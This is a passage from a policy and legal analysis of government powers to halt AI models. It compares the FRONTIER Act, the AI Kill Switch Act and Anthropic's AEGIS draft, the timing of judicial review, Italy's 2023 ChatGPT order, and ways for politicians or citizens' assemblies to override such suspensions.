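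The DMV's 2023 action against Cruise went much further. A human driver in San Francisco had hit a pedestrian and thrown her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The DMV found the cars unsafe and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, saying the company had not at first shown officials the video of the dragging. Cruise disputed this. The California Assembly Transportation Committee records that the company lost its permits for both driverless rides and driverless testing. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

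A mandate should make misleading the regulator a separate ground for suspension. When a company hides evidence such as a video, nobody else can estimate the probability of harm. If the body had to prove imminent harm before acting, the company would benefit from the concealment. Legislators could have the suspension end once the company hands over the evidence.

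## How long an order lasts and how courts review it

California's Department of Motor Vehicles set no end date when it suspended Cruise's permits in 2023. An open-ended order can outlast the danger that justified it, and a company that thinks an order is mistaken needs a judge to act before its customers leave. The FRONTIER Act addresses both problems in more detail than the other American proposals. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Trahan is reworking the July version, so the bill's timetable may still change.

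### One order from start to finish

Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, halting an AI model would require the Secretary of Commerce to make a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, with its factual basis and main reasons. But the Secretary could issue a provisional order before making that finding, on a "preliminary determination" alone. For example, the Secretary could use one after learning that a new model was helping strangers write malware for attacks on power grids. A final order would be possible only while a provisional one was in effect, so every halt would begin with a provisional order, and the full reasons could come after the model had stopped.

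The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard before the provisional order. The Secretary could skip these steps if the danger was too imminent to allow them, but would have to explain why in writing and soon afterwards offer the developer a chance to fix the problem. The order would take effect when the developer received it. It would have to describe the conduct that creates the risk, the conditions for lifting the order, and any repair that would remove the danger.

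| Date | Day | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 0 | The provisional order takes effect |
| 11 March | 10 | Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing |
| 10 April | 40 | Latest decision on a hearing the developer requested on day 10 |
| 15 April | 45 | The provisional order expires unless a final order replaces it |
| 14 July | 135 | The final order expires unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding |

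The Secretary may choose an officer to conduct the hearing. The developer can see all the information behind the order, and the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill doesn't define that phrase, but in federal rules for suspending contractors suspected of fraud, it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. If judges adopted that meaning, the Secretary would need much less than proof that a catastrophe is likely. That is sensible for rare disasters, where a 2% chance may justify a halt, but few developers would win at this stage under that standard.

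Asking for a hearing early helps the developer a little, because a provisional order lapses seven days after the hearing decision. If the developer applied on 2 March, the Secretary would have to decide by 1 April and issue any final order by 8 April. The longest halt on one finding would then be 128 days instead of 135.

The Secretary must lift an order once the developer meets its conditions or the danger passes, and must answer a request to lift it within 14 days. The Secretary can renew an order any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but every renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time. A halt could therefore last for years, though the Secretary would have to publish a new justification about every three months. The Secretary need not publish provisional orders, which would go only to the developer and to committees of Congress. A hospital that relied on the model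 might therefore not know for up to 45 days why its service had stopped.

### When a court can step in

The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a hearing, then review by the federal district court in Washington, then an appeal. It does not mention that the bill would bar courts from reviewing a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one. A Secretary could therefore shut down a model for six weeks, let the provisional order lapse, and never have a court examine the evidence. A second provisional order against the same activity would require materially different facts, but six weeks may be enough to ruin a product launch.

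The bill's exception for constitutional claims covers only claims that the emergency powers themselves, or the Secretary's structure or authority, violate the Constitution. A developer that did not challenge the Act itself but claimed the Secretary had used it to punish a critic would probably have to wait for a final order.

When a developer sues over a final order, the district court must set a schedule within ten days. The order stays in force in the meantime. Judges can ordinarily pause an agency's decision if the challenger will probably win and would suffer irreparable harm while waiting. The FRONTIER Act appears stricter, because it lets the court pause a final order "only if" the court determines that the order is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Read literally, that wording would require the developer to win the case to get the pause.

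Suppose the developer in the example sues on 15 April and wins on 15 June, which would be fast for a dispute over a technical record. By then the model has been off for 106 days, and the order has 29 days left.

Most AI models do not stay at the frontier long enough for such a victory to matter much. If the June halt of Claude Fable 5 had lasted 135 days, the model would have returned on 25 October, fifteen days before Anthropic released Fable 5.2. Google DeepMind's release of Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November was its fourth in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. A developer also could not simply release a successor during the halt, since the order would by default cover fine-tuned versions of the model.

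A developer that won would also get no compensation, because the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies, does not allow money damages. The case could probably continue after the order expired, although the government might argue that it had become pointless. Federal courts hear such cases if the dispute is too short-lived to finish in court and is likely to recur, and the Supreme Court held in 2016 that even two years was too short. A ruling at that stage could still settle what the Act means for later developers, but the developer that sued would not recover its losses.

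### Halt first, or ask a judge first

The AI Kill Switch Act would also let the government act before any court did. According to Anadolu, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider an order, and the restrictions would stay in place during that review. The company could later go to the federal appeals court in Washington. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's maximum civil penalty, though the FRONTIER Act adds up to ten years in prison for wilful violations.

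Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act reverses the sequence, since the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge before anything stopped.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | AEGIS draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders the halt | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | Federal judge |
| First chance to object | Before the order, unless the danger is too close | Within 48 hours of the order | In court |
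| First court ruling on the evidence | After a final order | After the order | Before the halt |
| Who gains from delay in court | The government | The government | The developer |

Speed is the obvious argument for letting an agency act first. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a dangerous model has to be taken down before the decision is disputed, because some mistakes with frontier AI are permanent. He concedes that officials might abuse the power.

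Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended court approval in a statement that Mowshowitz reprints. Cimino said that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, and that the company wants courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with dangerous workplaces and chemicals. He conceded that the bar must not be so high that nobody uses the power.

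The workplace comparison only partly supports Anthropic's draft. A federal safety inspector who finds factory workers in imminent danger cannot close the factory, so the Labor Department has to ask a judge for an order. But the judge can issue one lasting up to five days without first hearing from the employer, so Mowshowitz considers this rule nearly the same as halting first. For mines, where gas or a weak roof can kill within minutes, Congress went further in 1977 and let inspectors order miners out on the spot.

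The AEGIS draft would place a much heavier burden on the government. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, quotes a clause under which the court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators who tested the model. The court would also have to consider the harm a halt would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model running. This objection may be overstated, since the government's whole petition would be about the risk of catastrophe, which a judge would hardly ignore.

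Calvin's other objection is more serious. In a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he points out that the department would have to show that no alternative to a halt would prevent the catastrophe. To do that, officials would need to know what the developer could still do with its filters, accounts and servers. The company holds most of that knowledge, and the evaluator working inside it could be one it had hired. The draft would not require evaluators to hold a government licence.

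Calvin also thinks the draft would leave the public less protected than existing law does, because it appears to stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Anthropic told lawmakers that the draft's wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Cimino added that the draft does not replace the government's export controls or other national security powers. That seems to conflict with the clause that bars every other federal agency from suspending a model. If Cimino is right, the government could avoid the judge by repeating what it did in June.

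Charlie Bullock prefers the FRONTIER Act but offers a defence of weaker emergency powers. Someone who takes AI safety seriously might still want weaker powers if they did not trust the executive branch, because emergency powers are the provisions that a president who disliked a particular company could most easily abuse.

Whether an agency should need a judge's approval before halting a model depends on how the cost of delay compares with the cost of mistaken halts. Suppose that one alarm in five is real, and that a dangerous model has a 1% chance each day of causing $10 billion in damage. If a judge takes five days to approve a halt, the delay costs an average of 0.2 × 5% × $10 billion, or $100 million per alarm. An agency that halts the model at once avoids this cost, but four times out of five it halts a safe model. If a mistaken halt costs $10 million a day and lasts 45 days because no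 court can intervene sooner, mistakes cost an average of 0.8 × 45 × $10 million, or $360 million per alarm. With these invented figures, it is better to ask the judge first.

Halting first becomes the better choice if a court can review the halt within ten days, because mistakes then cost $80 million per alarm. It also becomes better if the potential damage is $100 billion, because a five-day delay then costs $1 billion, more than the mistakes cost even with slow review. Halting first therefore suits the largest dangers, and the main weakness of the FRONTIER Act is the 45 days without court review. Congress could let the Secretary halt a model for ten days and require a judge's approval for anything longer. The halt would then expire if the court had not ruled in time.

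American constitutional law probably allows the government to suspend an AI system before holding a hearing. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that Chicago could, without a hearing, seize and destroy food that its inspectors thought was rotten, partly because the owner could sue afterwards. An AI developer would have a weaker remedy, since it could not recover its losses. Developers might also argue that a model's output is speech. When Maryland required a censor to approve films, the Court ruled in 1965 that the censor had to go to court promptly and prove that the film was unprotected. Judges have not settled how far this reasoning covers AI models, but if they applied it, the ten-day design would be much safer legally than the 45-day one.

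The judge-first design has a drawback for Waldron's citizen, because a judge with life tenure would decide without deference how much evidence of danger is enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, an official who answers to a president would mostly make that choice. If an independent commission replaced the Secretary, neither design would involve anyone answerable to voters until the legislature responded. The case for early court review would then be stronger, since a president could not simply tell the commission to stop.

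### How closely judges look

Under the FRONTIER Act's "arbitrary, capricious" test, the usual one for federal agencies, a judge asks whether the agency considered the relevant facts and gave an explanation that fits them. The judge considers only the reasons the agency gave at the time, so government lawyers cannot defend the order with better ones in court. The agency could therefore lose a case because its written finding was careless, even if the evidence supported the order.

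In a 1983 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court said that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. If five teams of testers gave estimates of the chance of disaster ranging from 0.2% to 6%, a judge would probably accept any estimate in that range that the Secretary had explained.

Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). If the Secretary halted a model because it might help somebody build a weapon in eighteen months, a judge would have to decide whether that danger is "impending", and the Secretary's view would not bind her.

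This division affects the complaint that legislatures hand political choices to unelected officials. After *Loper Bright*, an agency cannot easily widen its mandate by reading an unclear word broadly, but the judge who now decides what the word means is also unelected and has life tenure. Congress can keep the choice only by writing clearer words. The ruling leaves officials most of their freedom in making the probability estimate, and a statute can still openly grant an agency discretion.

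Some evidence will be secret, but at a hearing under the FRONTIER Act the developer could see "all information on which the Secretary relied", and this part of the bill contains no exception for classified material. A Secretary who had learned of an attack from intercepted messages might therefore have to show them to the developer or build the case without them. Current constitutional law requires less disclosure. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell wind-farm projects near a US Navy site in Oregon. The federal appeals court in Washington held in 2014 that Ralls was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence, but not the classified evidence.

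The government can also win without relying on classified evidence. In January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market. The Court did not rely on the classified evidence that the government had filed, and it gave substantial respect to the government's judgement about a future threat. A court that took the same approach to AI would seldom overturn a halt that officials justified by national security.

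The FRONTIER Act's review would be late and deferential, but existing law offers developers even less. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, so Anthropic could not have brought an ordinary claim that the June order was arbitrary. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that a customer, the legal technology firm Legion LegalTech, did sue. The Commerce Department reserved the right to revisit the matter when it withdrew the controls.

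### Two courts and one company

The law the government uses can determine which court reviews its order. For example, the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic could challenge the designation made under the first, a defence procurement law, in an ordinary federal court in California. Challenges under the second, a 2018 law covering technology suppliers across the government, go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington.

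In California, Judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on 26 March 2026, according to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. In an August ruling, she called the designation retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the administration's position in contract negotiations, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. In September, the majority that upheld the parallel designation in Washington accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

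The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because Judge Lin examined why officials had acted, while the argument that succeeded in Washington was about whether the supplier posed a risk. An official can have a bad motive for pointing to a real danger. But the danger cited in this case was an odd reason to single out one supplier, because every developer can influence its own models. When a ground for exclusion applies to every supplier, officials can choose which one to exclude, and a court that looks only at the risk will not notice if they choose a critic. Judges who review suspension orders should therefore be able to ask how the agency treated similar models from other companies.

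Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to reconsider the September decision, arguing that it exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 10 November, more than eight months into the dispute, when a think tank aligned with Trump urged the court to refuse it (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). Anthropic could keep selling its models to other customers in the meantime, which a developer under a suspension order might not be able to do.

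The FRONTIER Act would send every challenge to a single district court, so two trial courts could not reach opposite results about the same order, and developers could not choose a sympathetic judge. However, all appeals would go to the appeals court that sided with the Pentagon, which a company that feared retaliation might not welcome.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

The Italian data protection authority's order of 30 March 2023 is the best-documented case of an independent body stopping a widely used AI system. The authority's president, Pasquale Stanzione, signed it alone under a rule for urgent cases, which required the four-member board to confirm it afterwards. The order took effect immediately and barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy.

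The order gave four main reasons. OpenAI had not told people that it was collecting their data. It appeared to have no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models. ChatGPT sometimes produced false information about people. And the company did not check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13. OpenAI had 20 days to respond and could be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover. The day after the order, it blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

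On 11 April the authority published conditions for lifting the order, most of them due by 30 April. OpenAI had to publish a clear notice about its use of data, and to rely on consent or legitimate interest for training instead of its contract with users. It had to let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, object to the use of their data and have false statements about them corrected or erased. It also had to ask users' ages when the service returned, introduce a proper age-checking system by the end of September, and run an information campaign in the Italian media. ChatGPT came back on 28 April after OpenAI made most of the changes.

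OpenAI chose to negotiate, so no judge ruled on whether the Italian authority had been right to stop the service. Anthropic also negotiated in June 2026. Both systems were back within a month, sooner than a court would normally have decided anything. The agency therefore has most of the bargaining power while a halt lasts, and could use it to obtain promises that the law does not require. The Italian authority gave some protection against this by publishing its conditions and tying them to data protection law. Anthropic's undertakings to the Commerce Department became public mostly through company statements and leaked letters.

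The authority's method also depends on the company wanting to return. In January 2025 it issued a similar order against the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which had told the authority that European law did not apply to it. Conditions for returning have little effect on a developer that does not accept the authority's jurisdiction.

The authority kept investigating OpenAI long after ChatGPT came back, and in December 2024 it announced a fine of €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, had failed to be transparent, had not reported a data breach in March 2023 and had lacked age checks. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it in March 2026. The annulment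 came almost three years after the original order and could not undo the four weeks OpenAI had gone without Italian customers.

### What the four weeks cost

Economists have used the Italian order as a natural experiment because it came without warning and affected only one country. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, 2023) tracks the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compares the change in Italy with the change in other European countries over the same days. Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two working days and then recovered. Google searches and traffic data suggest that it recovered because Italians quickly turned to tools that hide a user's location.

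The same economists' later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), used daily data on the quantity and quality of code from more than 36,000 GitHub users. Less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code after the order, while experienced programmers became less productive on routine tasks. Perhaps beginners had been losing time on ChatGPT's mistakes. Anyone who cites the 50% figure as the harm done by a ban should therefore add that the fall was brief and that the larger study did not find a uniform one.

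Share prices suggest a larger cost. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu et al., 2023) found that during the ban, share returns were about 9% lower for listed Italian companies whose work was more exposed to generative AI than for those less exposed. That is a large difference for the temporary loss of a four-month-old chatbot that many people could still reach. Investors may have been reacting to the prospect of stricter regulation in general, or something else may have affected technology shares that month. The comparison cannot fully separate these explanations.

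None of these studies measured what Italians gained from the order, such as the right to object to the use of their data. They also describe a time when few companies had built ChatGPT into their work. A comparable halt in 2026 would probably disrupt far more businesses, and programmers could not get around it by hiding their location if the developer had switched the model off worldwide, as Anthropic did in June. The Italian figures are therefore a poor guide to the harm a 135-day halt would do, and quite possibly a large underestimate.

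## Who can overrule the body

In 2023 Matteo Salvini could criticise the Italian order against ChatGPT, but no minister could lift it. An override is a procedure that lets elected politicians cancel a decision of a court or an independent body, and it would have let them lift the order. One premise of Bickel's objection is that a majority of the people's representatives cannot undo what unelected officials decide, and an override removes that premise. Commissioners could still suspend an AI system, but the suspension would last only while elected politicians were willing to leave it in place, and voters could hold those politicians responsible whether they cancelled it or not.

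Politicians should be able to reverse an order, but only openly and at some political risk. If a minister can cancel an order with a private phone call, the commissioners are only advisers, and a developer that dislikes an order will go straight to the minister. But if cancelling an order takes a constitutional amendment, voters and their representatives have practically no way to overrule unelected commissioners, which is the democratic objection to such a body in the first place.

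### Canada's notwithstanding clause

Section 33 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms lets the federal Parliament or a provincial legislature declare that a law will operate despite certain Charter rights. The declaration lapses after five years unless the legislature renews it. Every Canadian legislature must face an election at least every five years, so voters normally get a say before a renewal. Several western premiers made the clause a condition of accepting the Charter in 1981 because they wanted elected legislatures to settle important social questions.

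Legislatures had invoked the clause about 26 times by early 2026. Quebec accounted for eight of the first ten uses. The clause was used only once between 2002 and 2017, but five provinces have used it about a dozen times since 2018. The total depends on how one counts, since Alberta invoked the clause four times in one month of late 2025 through two statutes, one of which ended a teachers' strike (Koshan 2026, *The Notwithstanding Clause x 4 in Alberta*). The civil-liberties group BCCLA also lists a Quebec law from spring 2026.

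The political consequences of using the clause vary. Ontario used it in 2022 to stop education workers from striking, then repealed the law after a backlash (Campbell, 2022, *The Hill Times*). Quebec has faced much milder consequences for its 2019 ban on religious symbols for teachers, police officers and some other officials. It renewed the override in 2024, and on 27 November 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld most of the law. The chair of the school board that led the challenge called the ruling "the end of the legal road" and promised to raise the issue at every provincial election, according to CityNews' *Supreme Court of Canada upholds most of Quebec's secularism law* (2026).

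All seven judges accepted that Quebec had validly invoked the clause. Chief Justice Richard Wagner wrote that the Charter's framers saw it as "safeguarding the democratic nature of Canadian constitutionalism" (quoted in the Western Standard's *Senator pushes ahead with bill to restrict notwithstanding clause*). But four judges also held that courts may declare that a law violates Charter rights even while the clause keeps it in force, according to Torys' *Notwithstanding, But Not Without Scrutiny* (2026). Saskatchewan's Court of Appeal had reached the same view in 2025, reasoning that the clause gives legislatures the final decision but does not prevent courts from giving their opinion (Mondaq's *Judicial Review Notwithstanding The Charter's "Notwithstanding" Clause?*).

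A parliament could override a suspension order much as Canadian legislatures override certain Charter rights under the notwithstanding clause, by passing an Act stating that a named AI system may run despite the order. The permission might last six months instead of the clause's five years, and the body could keep publishing its findings in the meantime. Quebec invoked the clause before any court had ruled on the law it was protecting. A parliament that protected its welfare-fraud software that early would never have to confront the evidence against the software, so the statute creating the body could allow an override only after the body had published its reasons.

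Canada's clause also cannot override some rights, including the rights to vote and to sit in a legislature. The judges struck down only one part of Quebec's law, a requirement that members of the provincial assembly keep their faces uncovered. Legislators could similarly rule out overriding the suspension of a chatbot that misleads people about voting, since a governing majority may benefit from the errors.

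### Britain's declarations of incompatibility

British judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so Parliament does not need an override. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, a higher court that finds an Act incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights can only issue a declaration of incompatibility. The incompatible Act stays in force, and neither the government nor Parliament has a legal duty to change it, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Responding to human rights judgments* (2025). The ministry's list of declarations had reached number 63 by December 2025.

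Governments usually respond, but not always as the judges hoped. A Scottish court declared the ban on prisoners voting incompatible with human rights in 2007. MPs voted 234 to 22 in 2011 to keep the ban, and the government eventually made only small administrative changes. Responses can also be slow. Courts found many provisions of the 2023 Act on killings during the Northern Ireland conflict incompatible, and a committee of both Houses was still calling for improvements to the replacement bill in 2026 (Joint Committee on Human Rights' *NI Troubles Bill must improve to secure public support*).

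An AI body with this kind of power would publish a finding that a model was dangerous, and the model would keep running until a minister or parliament acted. This almost entirely answers the countermajoritarian objection. The arrangement might also survive *Trump v. Slaughter*, since the body would only investigate and report. But it gives up the speed that justified creating the body. As a compromise, a minister who received the finding could have 72 hours to halt the model or publish reasons for refusing. The FRONTIER Act sets a deadline for the private assessors' referrals but none for the Secretary's answer.

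### Reserve powers over central banks

The Bank of England has set interest rates independently since 1997, but the law lets the Treasury, after consulting the governor, give it directions on monetary policy in "extreme economic circumstances". A direction lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months even if they do.

In Australia, overruling the central bank makes the disagreement public. If the Treasurer and the Reserve Bank of Australia cannot settle a policy dispute, the government can impose its own policy and take responsibility for it. It must then give both Houses of Parliament its order, its reasons and the bank's opposing statement. In 2023 an independent review recommended abolishing the power, but Parliament kept it when it reformed the bank in 2024. Neither the British nor the Australian government has ever used its power.

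An AI version could let a minister lift a suspension order at once, provided parliament received the minister's reasons and the commissioners' objections within a few days. The order would come back into force unless parliament approved the minister's decision within, say, four weeks. This is faster than passing an Act and still ends in a recorded vote.

The record of central banks may make a government's power to overrule an independent body look safer than it would be for AI. A government that overruled its central bank would probably face higher borrowing costs within hours, because investors would expect more inflation. Investors would not react that way to a minister who switched a popular chatbot back on. The developer's shares would rise and its customers would be grateful, while the people at risk might never learn of the danger. Ministers might therefore use the power often, as Canadian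 provinces have recently used their own override power, unless the law itself deters them.

### Why Congress cannot simply cancel an order

The US Congress could once overrule officials quickly through the legislative veto. In many statutes, it delegated a power but kept the right to cancel particular decisions by a vote of one or both chambers, without the president's signature.

In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto, which had let Congress cancel executive decisions without passing a law. An immigration judge had let Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa, remain in the country, but the House of Representatives reversed that decision by its own resolution. The Court ruled for Chadha by seven votes to two. It held that the House had made law, and that Congress can do so only if both chambers pass a measure and present it to the president.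 Justice Byron White pointed out in dissent that the ruling undermined provisions in nearly 200 statutes.

Congress would have to pass a new law to cancel a suspension order, and the FRONTIER Act provides no special procedure for doing so. As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the Act requires the Secretary to send each order to four congressional committees within three days, with the written reasons and any technical assessment. The committees must also be told within seven days when an order ends and why, and receive a report on the use of the power at least every six months. Some of this information may be classified. The committees could hold hearings, threaten the department's budget or draft a bill, but they could not lift the order themselves.

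The Center for American Progress wants Congress to go further and provide for disclosure, access to courts and possibly a congressional override whenever an administration restricts an AI model, whatever legal authority it uses. Covering every legal authority matters because the June order against Anthropic relied on export controls, which the FRONTIER Act's reporting rules would not necessarily cover. The Center does not specify how the override would work, and *Chadha* leaves few options.

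The obvious congressional override is a resolution that both chambers pass and the president signs. But a president who supports the Secretary's order can veto the resolution, and would need only 34 senators to sustain the veto. In 2019 both chambers voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared at the Mexican border. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell well short of the two-thirds it needed to override him. A president who opposes an order does not need Congress, since he can dismiss a Secretary who refuses to lift it. A congressional override would therefore be most useful against commissioners whom the president could not dismiss, but under *Slaughter* such commissioners cannot issue federal suspension orders.

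Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge, suggested a better option in a 1984 lecture. Congress could make an official's decision take effect only if a new law confirmed it. Applied to AI, this could let the Secretary suspend a system alone for 45 days, after which the order would lapse unless both chambers and the president extended it. Either chamber could end a suspension by declining to vote for an extension, which is close to the power the House used against Chadha. This is lawful because Congress would be limiting how long the Secretary's power lasts, not reversing a decision.

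If a suspension ends unless Congress votes to keep it, a dangerous model could restart because the Senate was in recess, and no legislator would have to answer for it. Congress could reduce this problem by guaranteeing a vote before the deadline. It did something similar in the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which provides a fast procedure for cancelling new agency rules and stops a Senate minority from blocking the vote. Congress used it 20 times before 2025, mostly just after a change of president. But the Act excludes rules aimed at particular companies, so an AI law would need its own fast procedure.

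### When the body refuses to act

Overriding a suspension lets an AI system run again. People who think the body has wrongly left a dangerous system running need a different remedy, because there is no order to cancel.

People harmed by a model that is still running also have less access to the officials. A company whose model has been suspended has lawyers and millions of inconvenienced customers. The FRONTIER Act gives the developer ways to contest an order but gives nobody the right to request one. A hospital that had traced an attack to a particular model could write to the Secretary, but the Secretary could ignore the letter.

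American courts would rarely overrule a body that declined to suspend an AI system. In the early 1980s, prisoners on death row asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from executing people with drugs it had not approved for that purpose. The agency refused, and in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Congress can override that presumption by telling an agency when it must act. For example, an AI law could require the Secretary to respond to a referral from a licensed assessor and let a court review the response.

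European law gives outsiders more ways to press authorities to act. Under the AI Act, anyone with grounds to think a company has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to risks from a general-purpose model. Someone who complains to a data protection authority and hears nothing for three months can go to court. None of these routes entitles anyone to a suspension, but they make it harder for authorities to ignore concerns.

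Elected politicians could also order the halt themselves. This raises no countermajoritarian objection, and Fallon's argument for letting more than one institution stop a possible wrong supports it. But a president could abuse the power by using it against a critic, as Judge Lin found that officials had done to Anthropic. A minister's halt should therefore face the same court review as the body's own orders. Legislators could instead ban a named system by statute, although the US Constitution forbids them to punish a particular person without trial. TikTok argued that the forced-sale law violated this rule, and the federal appeals court in Washington rejected the argument in 2024.

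It is reasonable to make overruling a halt somewhat harder than ordering one, at least for the gravest dangers. Ministers can reverse a mistaken halt within days, though some customers will have left, whereas mistakenly restarting a model may lead to an epidemic. For a system that reads cancer scans, where a halt could itself harm patients, the override should be easy, or the body should have to arrange a replacement before it acts.

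### Letting the public decide

Every override described so far depends on elected politicians, who may be glad to leave a hard decision to someone else. Some writers therefore propose involving the public directly. The best-known method is the citizens' assembly, in which people chosen largely by lot hear from experts, deliberate and make recommendations.

Assemblies vary widely in power. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) sets out a scale, the Democracy Levels, that measures how much of a decision an authority has handed to a democratic process. The right-hand column applies the scale to deciding how much risk an AI model may pose before a commission must suspend it.

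| Level | Role of the public process | How a suspension body might use it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Commissioners set the limit themselves |
| 1 | Informs the authority | An assembly recommends a limit and commissioners may ignore it |
| 2 | Drafts a decision that stands unless the authority vetoes it by a set procedure | The assembly's limit applies unless commissioners publish a veto |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The assembly's limit applies |
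| 4 | Starts automatically when a condition is met | A new assembly meets whenever a model passes a set capability test |
| 5 | Also decides when and how the public takes part | Assemblies choose their own subjects and timing |

Ovadya and colleagues think the case for sharing power is strongest when a decision harms or benefits outsiders who cannot easily opt out, and when the effects justify the expense. One of their examples is setting safety thresholds for releasing very capable models. They also warn that moving up the scale with a poor process would bind everyone to a poor decision. Meta's Oversight Board reaches level 4 because its decisions on individual posts are binding, but it was never designed to represent the public.

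France's climate assembly shows what can go wrong at the lower levels. President Emmanuel Macron promised in 2019 to pass on the proposals of its 150 citizens unfiltered, but the government weakened or dropped many of them. The members later gave the government's response an average of 3.3 out of 10. The assembly also took about nine months, so a similar body could help set the tolerable risk but could not decide in an afternoon whether to halt a model that was helping hackers.

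*Beyond Individual Accountability* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2024) proposes such a division of labour. A national assembly would set the broad purposes for which people may use AI. Later assemblies would meet at intervals, so that they did not compete constantly with parliament. For government systems, a separate "control" power could stop or restrict a system within fixed limits. The idea of this power comes from the Chinese statesman Sun Yat-sen, and Taiwan has partly adopted it. Where a new branch of government is unrealistic, Bogiatzis-Gibbons suggests an agency whose board the legislature appoints and can dismiss only for good cause. US federal law now rules out both appointment by the legislature and the good-cause limit on dismissal for a body that enforces the law.

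Another approach is to give people better means of objecting. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, point out that when companies consult the public, the companies choose the questions and decide what to do with the answers. Cohen and Suzor think people need to be able to organise, appeal to somebody independent of the decision-maker, and get information from other sources. In September 2026, the British parliament's human rights committee found all this lacking. People often did not know AI was affecting them and struggled to challenge the results, and regulators could not block a dangerous release. The committee called for an independent AI oversight body, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* (2026).

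The right of petition that Lafont's argument supports would meet part of this need, especially if it set a deadline for replies. If a patients' group or union produced evidence of harm, the body would have to publish an answer within a month.

### Himmelreich's case against democratising AI

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich makes five objections to calls for broad public participation in AI decisions in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022). The demand rests on weak grounds, because AI does not generally need the special legitimation that participation is meant to supply. Participation would duplicate institutions that already govern AI, and it takes a great deal of time and money. The demand is also morally short-sighted, and it is the wrong response to the injustices that prompt it. Himmelreich would instead make the existing administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

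The objection about weak grounds does not apply to a suspension body, because an official order to switch off a company's chatbot is an exercise of state power and needs justification, whatever one thinks of the chatbot. *Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective* (Noorman and Swierstra, 2023) also points to AI in energy networks and other infrastructure, where its decisions bind people whether they like it or not.

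The stronger objections are that an assembly would be redundant and costly. Parliament already represents the public, and if it has written a clear mandate, an assembly that reconsidered each order would mostly add delay. Bogiatzis-Gibbons replies that a law can give an assembly a limited task and a fixed term, and that members need only judge values and question competing experts, not choose technical measures. This answers doubts about members' competence better than it answers the objection that an assembly would duplicate Parliament's work. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, argue more broadly that eight common sceptical arguments about democratizing AI look plausible but rest on misconceptions.

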